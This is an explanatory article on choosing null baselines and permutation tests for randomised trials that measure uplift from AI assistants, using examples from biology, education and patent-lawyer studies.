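# Choosing null baselines for measuring AI uplift in controlled trials

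## What an uplift trial compares

An uplift trial measures how access to an AI assistant changes people's success at a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to an AI group or a control group, give both groups the same task, and compare their scores. Uplift is the change that AI access causes, and it can be zero or negative. Trials now cover office work, university courses and laboratory biology.

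Two groups of people would differ a little even if neither had the AI, so a difference between the trial's groups does not by itself show that the AI had an effect. Researchers therefore need a null baseline, a description of the results they would expect if the AI had no effect.

### From recruitment to comparison

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone first received four hours of training in using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers then randomised participants in a single batch, 77 to the AI group and 76 to the control group. The control group could use the internet but not LLMs, which the researchers blocked on its computers and on the network. The AI group had the same internet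 access plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, and assessors judged each task without knowing who was in which group. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the control group completed it.

Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counted them as non-completers in their assigned groups, so it still compared the two original randomized groups.

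Minor procedural details can change what the comparison means. Both groups in the biology trial had the LLM training, so the training cannot explain a difference between them. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an online experiment with a work task in which only the participants who had the AI (a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4.1) saw a short tutorial on how to use it. The difference between those groups is therefore the combined effect of the assistant and its tutorial, which may well be the quantity of interest but is not quite the same as the effect of the assistant alone.

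The groups also do not have to be equal in size. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) describes a trial in which 318 university students each took a course in Python or game theory. Within each course, the researchers assigned twice as many students to the AI group as to the group without an LLM, for totals of 212 and 106. They also excluded students who had already learned the subject, since those students would have little to gain from any help.

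### Two results for each person

Statisticians describe what such a trial estimates in terms of potential outcomes. Each participant has two possible results, one with the AI and one without it, and the AI's effect on that person is the difference between them. The table below gives invented results for six people, with 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Participant | Result with AI | Result without AI | Effect of AI |
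|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Four of the six would succeed with the AI and three without it, so the average effect is one sixth, or about 17 percentage points. The AI changes nothing for three people and makes E worse off. Researchers never see a complete table like this, because each participant either gets the AI or does not. Half of the entries always stay hidden, as the statistician Peng Ding points out in his textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023).

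Testing the same person twice, first without the AI and then with it, does not show how that person would have done on the second test without it. Ding treats the same person at two different times as two separate units. A participant who fails on Monday without the AI and succeeds on Tuesday with it might have succeeded on Tuesday anyway, after a day's practice.

A trial can recover the average effect of a treatment if assignment is unrelated to who would benefit. Ding's textbook illustrates this with a simulation of 500 patients, in which a treatment lowers an outcome score by about 0.5 on average. A "perfect doctor" treats exactly those patients whom the treatment would not harm. The treated patients then score 2.17 higher than the untreated, partly because the simulated patients who benefit would also have done well without treatment. When a coin flip decides who is treated, the difference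 is −0.55, close to the true effect. Comparing people who chose to use an AI tool with people who chose not to risks the same bias as the perfect doctor's assignment.

If chance gives the AI to A, B and D of the six invented participants, all three succeed, compared with two of the other three, and the AI appears to raise the success rate by 33 percentage points. If it goes to A, C and E, one of them succeeds, compared with two of the others, and the AI appears to lower the rate by 33 points. Averaged over all 20 ways of picking three people from six, the difference is exactly one sixth, the true effect. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, and *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan, 2025) shows that the difference in averages is unbiased in general. Randomisation prevents systematic error in one direction, but the estimate from a single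 small trial can still be far from the true effect.

Randomised groups are comparable but not identical. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a commentary on the standard reporting guideline for medical trials, states that random assignment does not guarantee similar groups, but that any differences at the start result from chance rather than bias. It calls for a table of the groups' starting characteristics but advises against running significance tests on it, because any differences are already known to be due to chance.

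Random assignment also lets researchers work out how large a difference between the groups chance alone would tend to produce, because they know exactly how the groups were formed. Ronald Fisher, who set out this use of randomization in 1935, called it the "reasoned basis" for statistical inference.

All of this rests on two conditions. First, one participant's result must not depend on who else has the AI. This condition fails if members of the AI group pass tips to the control group. Second, "the AI" must mean the same thing for everyone, which isn't true if some participants use an older version of the model than others.

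### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 people in the AI group succeed and 20 of 100 in the control group. The uplift is

30% − 20% = 10 percentage points, or, as a ratio, 30% ÷ 20% = 1.5.

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the success rate on the core sequence was 5.2% with the AI and 6.6% without it, an uplift of −1.4 percentage points and a ratio of 0.79.

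Either the ratio or the difference can mislead on its own. Success rates of 0.3% and 0.2% also have a ratio of 1.5, yet they differ by only one person in a thousand. The difference depends heavily on how often the control group succeeds, so it carries over less well to other populations. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* therefore recommends reporting both. But according to the *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, surveys of published trials with yes-or-no outcomes found that only 8% to 20% did so.

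### The vocabulary of the test

The null hypothesis is the exact statement of "no effect" that researchers test their data against. In the biology trial, nine of the 153 participants finished the core sequence. If the AI changed nobody's result, those nine would have finished in either group, and random assignment alone determined how many of them were in the AI group. One assignment might put two of them there, and another might put seven. The null distribution is the spread of these counts across all possible assignments.

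The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one the researchers got. Hong and colleagues wanted to know whether the AI raised success, so "extreme" meant favourable to the AI group. Four of the nine finishers were in that group. If the AI had no effect, four or more would be in it about three times in four (p = 0.759).

Researchers declare an effect when the p-value is at or below a cut-off called the significance level, or alpha, which is usually 0.05. Alpha is the risk they accept of declaring an effect when the null hypothesis is true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, insist on distinguishing alpha, which researchers fix in advance as part of the design, from the p-value, which they calculate from the data.

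Power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a stated size. If the invented success rates of 30% and 20% were the true rates, a test for a difference in either direction, with 100 people per group and an alpha of 0.05, would detect the effect only about 37% of the time. Reaching 80% power, a common target, would take roughly 290 people per group.

A confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval contains, roughly, every effect size that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. In a large trial, researchers can compute it as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error measures how much the estimate would vary if they could repeat the trial. For 30 successes against 20, the interval runs from about −2 to 22 percentage points. For the biology trial's main outcome, the interval for the ratio runs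 from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit both an AI that cuts success by three quarters and one that multiplies it by two and a half. The p-value of 0.759 is therefore poor evidence that the AI was useless. With only nine successes in total, the trial provided little evidence about the main outcome in either direction.

The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because it is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true. The calculation also assumes everything else about the set-up, including that the randomisation worked and that nobody picked the analysis for its result. Greenland and colleagues stress that a small p-value does not show which of these assumptions failed. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how more than 15,000 students,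 researchers and professionals interpret such results, and found widespread errors in every group, including people who teach statistics.

### What "baseline" and "shuffling" refer to

The word "baseline" has at least four meanings in work on uplift. Often it means the control condition, such as the internet without AI. It can also mean a reference point for comparing trials with one another or over time, and *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for this sense. Elsewhere it means a participant's score before the main part of the trial. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), for example, everyone solved two puzzles without AI to establish "baseline problem-solving ability", and then five more under their assigned condition. Such scores help researchers allow for chance differences between the groups, but they cannot replace a control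 group, because participants' performance can change over time for reasons other than AI. Some people also use "baseline" for the null distribution, the results to expect from chance. A null baseline includes the control condition, the null hypothesis and the null distribution.

"Shuffling" causes a similar problem because it has three meanings. In the analysis, it means reassigning the group labels after everyone has finished, to build the null distribution. During a trial, it can mean giving people AI replies to somebody else's question, known as mismatched assistance. Only this kind changes the help participants receive, so it creates a new control condition. Before grading, it means mixing the two groups' work so that graders can't tell from the order who had the AI, which protects the scores from their expectations. A trial could use all three, so readers of a report that mentions only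 "a shuffled control" can't tell which it means.

### Three choices that can change the verdict

To build a null baseline, researchers must choose what to compare the AI group with, which null hypothesis to test, and what threshold a result must pass. These choices can affect whether a trial finds an effect. On one task in the trial by Hong and colleagues, 53 of 77 people in the AI group succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 in the control group, a difference of nearly 14 percentage points. The p-value was 0.059, so the researchers could not declare an effect at an alpha of 0.05.

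The p-value depends on what the AI group is compared with. If the control group had been denied the internet as well as the AI, and only 30 of its 76 members had succeeded (an invented figure), the p-value would have fallen below 0.001 with no change in how the AI group performed. The p-value also depends on which participants are compared. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with the AI and 40 of 64 without it, and the p-value was 0.025. That result is significant at the 0.05 level, but it is weaker evidence because participants kept attending or dropped out after randomisation, so chance alone no longer determined who was in each group.

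Both of those real p-values come from tests against zero uplift. A decision-maker might care only about an uplift of more than 10 percentage points. The regular attenders' 17-point difference gives a p-value of about 0.18 (by a standard approximation) against the null hypothesis that the uplift is 10 points or less, so the effect is no longer statistically significant.

A stricter threshold can make a significant result non-significant, even if the data and hypothesis stay the same. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a cut-off of 0.005 for novel claims. A p-value of 0.025 doesn't meet that cut-off, even when the null hypothesis is zero uplift.

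## Shuffling group labels to get a null distribution

A permutation test compares a trial's result with the results the same people would have produced under other random assignments if the AI had no effect on anyone. It works in trials of any size, but it matters most in small ones, where the usual formulas can be badly wrong.

### The test step by step

Suppose a trial randomly assigns five of ten people to use the AI. Four people in the AI group succeed at the task, compared with one in the control group.

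The researchers first choose a test statistic, a number that measures how far the result favours the AI group. Here it can be the number of successes in the AI group, which is four.

They then assume the sharp null, the hypothesis that the AI changed no participant's result. The five people who succeeded would then have succeeded in either group, and the other five would have failed in either group. A trial shows each participant's result in only one group, but the sharp null lets the researchers fill in the result for the other group.

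The researchers can now work out what any other assignment would have produced. There are 252 ways to pick five people out of ten for the AI group. For each one, the researchers move the labels, leave the results as they are, and count the successes in the new AI group.

| Successes in the AI group | Number of assignments |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 |
| 5 | 1 |

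These counts are the null distribution. In 26 of the 252 assignments, the AI group has four or more successes, so the one-sided p-value is 26 ÷ 252 = 0.103. If the AI had no effect, random assignment alone would produce a result at least this favourable about one time in ten, even though success was four times as common with the AI. A two-sided test also counts the 26 assignments in which the AI group has one success or none, which doubles the p-value to 0.206.

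The statistic could also be the difference in average scores or in the median time to finish. Branson and Bind (2017), in *Randomization-based Inference for Bernoulli-Trial Experiments and Implications for Observational Studies*, advise choosing one that is sensitive to the kind of difference the researchers most want to detect. Any choice gives a valid p-value if the researchers make it before seeing the results. If they try several statistics and keep the smallest p-value, they are more likely to mistake a chance difference for an effect.

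### Why the test is exact

Statisticians call the permutation test exact because, if the sharp null is true, the probability of declaring an effect is at most alpha, whatever the size of the trial or the distribution of scores. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, give a short proof. Under the sharp null, every assignment would have produced the same scores, so we can calculate the p-value that each of the 252 assignments would have given. Because of how the p-value is defined, at most a fraction alpha of the assignments can have one at or below alpha. The actual assignment is drawn at random from the 252, so the probability that its p-value is at or below alpha is at most alpha.

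The usual formulas don't guarantee this in small samples. A z-test approximates the null distribution with a bell curve, and for the ten-person trial it gives a one-sided p-value of 0.029. Researchers using it would declare an effect at the 0.05 level, even though the true probability of a result at least this extreme under the sharp null is 0.103.

Fisher illustrated the test in 1935 with an experiment on tea. A colleague claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and gave them to her in random order. She had to identify the four with the milk in first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone who couldn't tell the difference would get all four right one time in 70. She would get at least three right 17 times in 70, or about 24% of the time, so three correct answers would be weak evidence.

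Hemerik and Goeman point out that these probabilities hold even if the taster favours some patterns of answers, because they come from the random order of the cups. Similarly, participants in an uplift trial may differ greatly in skill, and the researchers need not know how, because the only randomness the test relies on is the random assignment.

The statistician E. J. G. Pitman developed the method in three papers in 1937 and 1938. According to *Randomized Empirical Processes by Algebraic Groups, and Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses* (Dobler, 2019), one of them extended it to correlations by shuffling which values are paired. The amount of calculation limited the method's use for decades, but no longer does. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) cites a reanalysis of 53 experiments from leading economics journals, which found that randomisation-based methods gave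 more robust results than conventional ones.

### Fisher's exact test

When the outcome is success or failure, nobody has to list the assignments one by one. Let N be the number of participants, n the number in the AI group, and K the number of successes in both groups together. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, the probability that exactly k successes fall in the AI group is

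C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) ÷ C(N, n).

For four successes in the invented trial, this is 5 × 5 ÷ 252 = 25/252. Adding the 1/252 for five successes gives 26/252 again. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, so for a yes-or-no outcome in a trial that simply splits people into two groups of fixed size, Fisher's exact test and the permutation test are the same.

The formula treats both the group sizes and the total number of successes as fixed. Fisher fixed both in the tea experiment, because there were four cups of each kind and the taster knew she had to pick four. In an uplift trial, the researchers fix only the group sizes, but under the sharp null the total number of successes would be the same under every assignment, so the formula still applies.

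Hong and colleagues planned a z-test for their biology trial but switched to Fisher's exact test because so few people succeeded. They decided this before they knew who was in which group. The z-test would have given a p-value of about 0.64 instead of 0.759, so the switch didn't change the conclusion, though it could have if the result had been closer to the threshold.

### The smallest p-value a trial can produce

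In the ten-person trial, the most favourable result is five successes in the AI group and none in the control group. Only one of the 252 possible assignments produces it, so the smallest attainable p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. The next smallest is 0.103. At an alpha of 0.05, the researchers would declare an effect only after a perfect split, so their risk of a false positive is 0.4% rather than the nominal 5%, and the test has less power to detect a real effect.

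The smallest possible p-value also depends on how many people succeed. If only two of the ten had succeeded, both would be in the AI group in 56 of the 252 assignments. The p-value could not have fallen below 0.22, so no result could have been significant.

Larger trials can have the same problem when successes are rare. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, nine people completed the core sequence. If seven of them had been in the AI group, the p-value would have been about 0.087. Significance at the 0.05 level would have required at least eight, which gives a p-value of about 0.018. Researchers can do this calculation before a trial starts, for the number of successes they expect and for a much lower number.

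If the ten participants receive scores instead of a pass or fail, and no two assignments give the same difference in averages, the possible p-values are multiples of 1/252. The researchers could then declare an effect at p-values up to 12/252, or 0.048, which uses almost all of the 5% risk they had accepted. The smallest possible p-value would still be 1/252.

### Sampling the shuffles in larger trials

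There are about 7 × 10⁴⁴ ways to choose 77 people out of 153, far too many to list. For larger trials, a computer draws a random sample of B reassignments and counts the number, b, that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. The p-value is

p = (1 + b) ÷ (1 + B).

With 9,999 random reassignments, of which 312 are at least as extreme (invented numbers), this gives 313 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0313.

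The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the actual assignment, which is one of the assignments the randomisation could have produced. Its result is the observed result, so it always counts as at least as extreme. A permutation p-value can therefore never be zero. With 999 random reassignments, the smallest possible value is 0.001.

Leaving out the ones and using b ÷ B is a common mistake. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found it in textbooks, published papers and software. Although b ÷ B is an unbiased estimate of the p-value that a full list would give, it sometimes falls below alpha when the full p-value is above it, which produces extra false positives. By their formula, a test at the 0.05 level has a true false-positive rate of 9.5% with 20 reassignments, 5.9% with 100 and 5.1% with 1,000. Stricter thresholds need more reassignments.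 With 100 reassignments and an alpha of 0.005, the true rate is about 1%, twice the intended rate.

Phipson and Smyth were mainly concerned with genetics, where researchers run thousands of tests at once. With 30,000 genes and 1,000 reassignments for each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect. Those p-values would still be zero after any correction for the number of tests.

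*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the added ones is exact when no two reassignments in the sample give the same result. Software usually allows repeats, and the formula then gives a p-value that is slightly too large, which makes the test conservative. Phipson and Smyth work out a case with five people per group and 100 random reassignments. If none is as extreme as the real result, the formula gives 0.0099, while the exact value is 0.0080.

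Two analysts who draw different random samples of reassignments will also get slightly different p-values. Near 0.05, the typical discrepancy from the full p-value is about 0.007 with 999 reassignments and 0.002 with 9,999. Fixing the number of reassignments and the random seed in advance is sensible because it prevents analysts from redrawing until the p-value falls below the significance threshold.

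### Shuffling the way the trial randomised

The main rule for a permutation test is that the shuffling must follow the same procedure the researchers used to randomise, so that each assignment is as likely as it was in the original randomisation. Dobler warns that a test is in general not exact if the shuffling breaks this rule, or if the null hypothesis concerns only the average effect.

The safest approach is to rerun the original randomisation program with new seeds. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, an independent statistician assigned the groups with a program seeded from a public source of random numbers, and the code is available to anyone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends recording the software, the seed, the ratio between the groups and who carried out the randomisation. Without such a record, an outside analyst can only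 guess which shuffles are legitimate.

Hemerik and Goeman discuss "balanced" permutations, which always move exactly half of each group into the other. A test that uses them tends to produce far too many false positives, even though mixing the old groups equally seems like a good way to imitate "no effect". The actual assignment is not among these shuffles, so the proof that the test is exact no longer holds.

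A similar issue arises when researchers enlarge the control group with people from an earlier study. Nobody randomised those people, so they could never have been in the AI group. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) applies the principle "analyze as you randomize". Analysts should shuffle labels only among the trial's randomised participants and keep the added people in the control group in every shuffle.

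#### Strata

Many trials divide people into strata, such as beginners and experts, and randomise separately within each. Analysts must then shuffle the labels within each stratum. One trial had a Python course and a game theory course, and assigned twice as many students to the AI group in both. Every shuffle would have to keep that ratio within each course.

Hong and colleagues randomised separately within the morning and afternoon sessions, but Fisher's exact test shuffles the group labels across both sessions. If their procedure amounted to a coin flip for each person, this makes no difference, because every way of forming groups of 77 and 76 was equally likely. If it fixed the number of AI places in each session, a test that matched the design exactly would shuffle labels only within sessions. The p-value is 0.759, so the choice is very unlikely to change the conclusion.

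Shuffling within strata usually narrows the null distribution, because no shuffle can put most of the strong performers into one group. This made a difference in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of how generative AI affects what students learn from maths problems. The study compares text problems, which students can easily hand to an AI, with problems based on graphs or interactive displays, which they can't. In the main analysis of retention, 1,000 shuffles of the problem labels gave a p-value of 0.056, while shuffling only among problems of similar difficulty gave 0.027.

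In a randomised trial, the design would determine which of these two p-values is right. But the labels here, which mark whether an AI could answer each maths problem, were not randomly assigned, so both p-values depend on the assumption that the labels are interchangeable. They are a useful check on the study's other calculations, but they are not exact tests. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) suggests using "randomization" for the physical act that justifies the inference and "permutation" for the algorithm, which can be run on any labels.

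#### Pairs

In a paired trial, researchers match participants on a trait such as prior skill and flip a coin to decide which member of each pair gets the AI. The only valid shuffles swap labels within pairs, so n pairs have 2ⁿ possible assignments. The example below uses invented scores for five pairs.

| Pair | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 28 | 3 |
| 2 | 45 | 41 | 4 |
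| 3 | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| 4 | 70 | 66 | 4 |
| 5 | 84 | 79 | 5 |

The person with the AI did better in every pair, so any swap would make the result less favourable. Only the real assignment, out of 32 possible ones, gives a result this favourable, so the p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. If analysts ignored the pairs and shuffled all ten people, the large differences in skill would obscure the small differences within pairs, and the p-value would be about 0.4.

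Ignoring pairs can also make a p-value too small. Suppose the outcome is pass or fail and, in all five pairs, the person with the AI passes and the other fails. The correct p-value is again 1/32, but shuffling labels across all ten people gives 1/252. That would meet the 0.005 cut-off for novel claims, even though 1/32 is the smallest p-value that shuffling within five pairs can give.

Researchers can use the same shuffles to find which effect sizes fit the data. To test the hypothesis that the AI adds a given number of points to everyone's score, they can subtract that number from the AI group's scores and run the test again, as Branson and Bind explain. In the example above, the p-value stays at 1/32 for any number below 3 and rises to 4/32 at 3. The researchers could therefore reject any constant effect smaller than 3 points at the 0.05 level.

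#### Teams

Researchers who randomise whole teams or classes must also shuffle the group labels by whole team or class. Bai and colleagues cite a survey of leading economics journals from 2001 to 2016, in which more than 75% of randomised experiments assigned people in clusters like these.

Randomizing clusters instead of individuals greatly reduces the number of possible assignments. There are about 138 billion ways to split 40 individuals into two equal groups. If the same 40 people work in eight teams of five and four teams get the AI, there are only 70 possible assignments, and the smallest attainable p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. The researchers would need more teams to lower it, because adding people to each team doesn't change the number of assignments.

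### Several answers from each person

Participants in uplift trials often do many tasks each. If the researchers randomised people, each shuffle must give all of a person's answers the same group label. Shuffling the labels separately for each answer treats every answer as if it came from a different person, which produces too many false positives.

Suppose each person completes ten tasks, and any two answers by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, because some people are better at the tasks than others. If a single answer has variance σ², the variance of a person's average over m answers with correlation ρ is

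(σ² ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If a person's ten answers were independent, the variance of their mean score would be σ² ÷ 10. A correlation of 0.3 between the answers multiplies that variance by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Shuffling individual answers spreads each person's answers across both groups, which removes the correlation. The variance of the null distribution is then too small by a factor of 3.7, and its standard deviation by a factor of about 1.9.

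In a large trial, researchers using a one-sided test at the 0.05 level conclude that there is an effect when the result is more than 1.645 standard deviations above zero. If the standard deviation they use is 1.92 times too small, the threshold is actually 1.645 ÷ 1.92 = 0.86 true standard deviations above zero. Chance alone produces a result that high about 20% of the time, which is four times the intended false-positive rate. For a two-sided test, the false-positive rate is about 31%.

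Adding tasks makes this worse. With 50 tasks per person and the same correlation, the variance is 15.7 times too small, and the one-sided false-positive rate rises to about 34%. Researchers can easily fix this by averaging each person's answers and shuffling the averages. In a trial with 40 people and ten tasks each, the 400 answers carry only as much information as about 108 independent ones, and shuffling the averages accounts for this automatically.

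Some trials randomise tasks within each person instead, as the evaluation organisation METR did with software developers. The correct shuffle then swaps group labels only among the same person's tasks, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out.

Group labels are harder to shuffle in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which had 57 participants in two cohorts. The 47 with a science or engineering background each worked in a single condition, and most completed one task. Their conditions were assigned at random, so analysts could shuffle the labels across people. The other ten participants alternated between working with and without the AI from one task to the next, following a fixed rule. If a coin flip had decided each person's starting condition, there would have been 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible assignments. Because the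 rule was fixed, there is no random draw to repeat, and a permutation test would have to assume that the order of the tasks didn't matter.

### Tasks, graders and rooms that participants share

Participants in a trial also share questions, graders and equipment, any of which can affect many scores at once. If everyone answers the same questions, a difficult question lowers both groups' scores without favouring either. If participants answer different questions, one group may get easier ones. Zhang and colleagues asked their ten alternating participants to work on whichever set of questions had the fewest completed tasks, so the mix of questions in each condition depended partly on timing. Their statistical model for comparing written responses between the two conditions included separate terms for each participant and each question.

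Even with identical questions, shuffling people's group labels supports a conclusion only about those questions. A trial with 200 participants and three tasks may give strong evidence that the AI helped on those tasks, but little evidence about whether it would help on a fourth.

Differences in strictness between graders don't bias the comparison if each grader marks work from both groups in a mixed order, because a harsh grader then lowers scores in both. If one grader marks the AI group and another marks the control group, any difference in strictness looks like uplift. Shuffling the labels cannot detect this, because it assumes that each person would have scored the same in the other group, but a different grader would have marked their work there. Hong and colleagues mixed the two groups' samples before assessment. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends measuring how well graders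 agree and checking whether their standards drift during the trial.

Rooms can cause the same problem. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the two groups worked in separate spaces. A faulty instrument in one space could have affected many people in one group and nobody in the other. Nothing indicates that this happened, but shuffling people's labels could not have revealed it.

### When participants affect one another

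*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, warns that participants who know each other or work in the same place may share information, which gives the control group indirect help from the AI. Statisticians call this spillover.

A test of the sharp null remains valid when there is spillover. If the AI affected nobody, either directly or through other people, the results would be the same under every assignment, so shuffling the labels still gives a valid null distribution. A small p-value is therefore still good evidence that the AI affected someone. A large p-value is harder to interpret, because tips from the AI group can raise the control group's scores and hide a real benefit.

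Testing for the spillover itself, such as whether it helps to have a teammate with AI access, takes more care. Basse, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Randomization tests for peer effects in group formation experiments*, show how simple shuffling can go wrong. In their example, seven students live in one room of three and two rooms of two, and three of the students have a particular trait. The researchers want to compare students who have no roommate with the trait and students who have one. If they shuffle these two labels freely, they can produce a pattern where each of the three students with the trait has exactly one roommate who shares it, which is impossible because three people cannot split into pairs. In the designs that Basse and colleagues study, shuffling works if it swaps labels only between students who are alike on the trait.

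Researchers can also prevent much of the spillover by randomising whole teams or classes, if people talk mainly within them. Most tips then stay inside one condition, but there are fewer possible assignments.

### What shuffling cannot repair

Shuffling group labels accounts only for chance differences between groups from the original random assignment. If something other than the AI made the groups different after randomisation, the p-value can be misleading even if it is calculated correctly.

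Dropout is the most common example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI has no effect on success and that 40 of 100 people succeed in each group. Thirty of the unsuccessful people in the AI group get frustrated with the tool and leave. If the researchers analyse only those who stayed, the success rate is 40 out of 70 (57%) with the AI and 40 out of 100 without it. Shuffling the labels of the remaining 170 people gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.02, even though the AI had no effect on success. Counting the people who left as unsuccessful, as Hong and colleagues did in their main analysis, brings the difference back to zero. This works here because those people would have failed even if they had stayed. If some of them would have succeeded, the analysis would measure the effect of AI access on the chance of both staying and succeeding.

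Unblinded grading causes a similar error. If graders know who had the AI and are more generous with borderline work from that group, the shuffle counts the extra marks as part of the participants' own performance. More shuffles will not fix this, and a larger trial would only make the graders' bias more statistically significant.

Shuffling group labels cannot make up for a badly chosen control condition. If the treatment group has both the AI and the internet and the control group has neither, even a very small p-value cannot show how much of the difference came from the AI.

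## No effect on anyone, or no effect on average

Permutation tests assume the sharp null, the hypothesis that the AI changed nobody's result. Many researchers mainly want to know whether it changed the average result, and using a test designed for the sharp null can lead them to the wrong conclusion about that.

### The two hypotheses

Write Yᵢ(1) for participant i's result with the AI and Yᵢ(0) for the same person's result without it. The AI's effect on that person is τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). For N participants, the hypotheses are

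sharp null: τᵢ = 0 for every participant,

weak null: (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N) ÷ N = 0.

If the sharp null is true, so is the weak null, but the weak null can be true when the sharp null is false. The table below shows both scores, out of 100, for four invented people.

| Participant | Score with AI | Score without AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 48 | +10 |
| B | 62 | 52 | +10 |
| C | 38 | 48 | −10 |
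| D | 42 | 52 | −10 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The AI helps two people, harms two and leaves the average unchanged. It also widens the range of scores from 48–52 to 38–62. If the AI had added the same number of points to everyone's score, the spread would have stayed the same, so a change in spread too large to be chance is evidence that the effects vary. But effects can also vary without changing the spread. If the AI turned two passes into fails and two fails into passes, the results would be just as spread out as before.

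The weak null is harder to test because it leaves the missing results unknown (Wu and Ding, 2018, *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments*). If A gets the AI and scores 58, the sharp null implies that A would also have scored 58 without it. Under the weak null, A's score without the AI could be almost anything, as long as the effects average to zero across everyone, so researchers can't work out what each reassignment would have produced.

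### Why AI help may have uneven effects

An assistant can help some people who would otherwise have been stuck, while its wrong answers mislead others who would otherwise have been right. A trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota found a similar pattern. The students wrote a legal memo without AI, then all used AI to revise it. According to the researchers' summary in the National Law Review, *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?*, the revisions improved the weaker memos but often made the strong ones worse.

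Some of that pattern could be regression to the mean. Memos that scored unusually high or low the first time, partly by luck, would tend to score closer to the average the second time, with or without AI. Every student revised with AI, so the study had no AI-free group from which to estimate the size of this tendency.

### Junior and senior patent lawyers

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) compared randomised groups over three months. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the paper, describes the design. The researchers recruited 133 patent lawyers from 11 US firms and randomised them within each firm, separately for those above and below the firm's median experience. The 90 lawyers in the AI group could use a drafting assistant from Google Labs, and the 43 in the control group used their usual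 legal tools. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), attributes the two-to-one split to recruiting constraints and Google's goals for acquiring users.

The lawyers drafted one patent after about 10 days and another after about 90, and only the AI group could use AI for these tasks. At 90 days, both groups also corrected a flawed patent draft without using AI. Two patent attorneys, who did not know which group each lawyer was in, graded each piece of work.

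The drafts that the AI group wrote with the assistant scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the control group's at 10 days and 0.38 higher at 90 days. On the unaided correction task, senior lawyers (at least seven years' experience) scored 0.45 standard deviations higher if they had been in the AI group. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that their scores split, with more strong ones and more weak ones.

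If AI access really widened the spread of the juniors' scores without changing their average, it must have improved some juniors' judgement and worsened others'. The sharp null would then be false for the juniors as a group, even though the weak null would be true. The trial cannot identify which juniors gained, because each lawyer was in only one group.

The evidence for this is thin, because only 24 juniors completed the unaided task, 17 in the AI group and seven in the control group. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from seven people has a 95% interval from about 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate, so the control group's true spread is very uncertain. The average is uncertain too. If the juniors' scores had a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, the standard error of the difference would be

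√(1/17 + 1/7) = 0.45.

A 95% interval around a difference of zero would then run from about −0.9 to 0.9. That range includes the seniors' gain of 0.45, so the juniors may have gained as much as the seniors.

Dropout adds some uncertainty for both levels of experience, because about 31% of the AI group and 33% of the control group did not complete the unaided task. The similar rates are reassuring, but different kinds of lawyers might still have dropped out of each group. Google also had an interest in the results. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*, reports that Google supplied the tool, conducted the study, paid its direct costs and employed six of the seven authors.

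A permutation test could check the sharp null for the juniors by comparing the spread of the two groups' scores instead of their averages. It would have to shuffle the group labels within firms and experience levels, as the original randomisation did. A small p-value would be evidence that the AI changed at least one junior's score, even if the two averages were identical.

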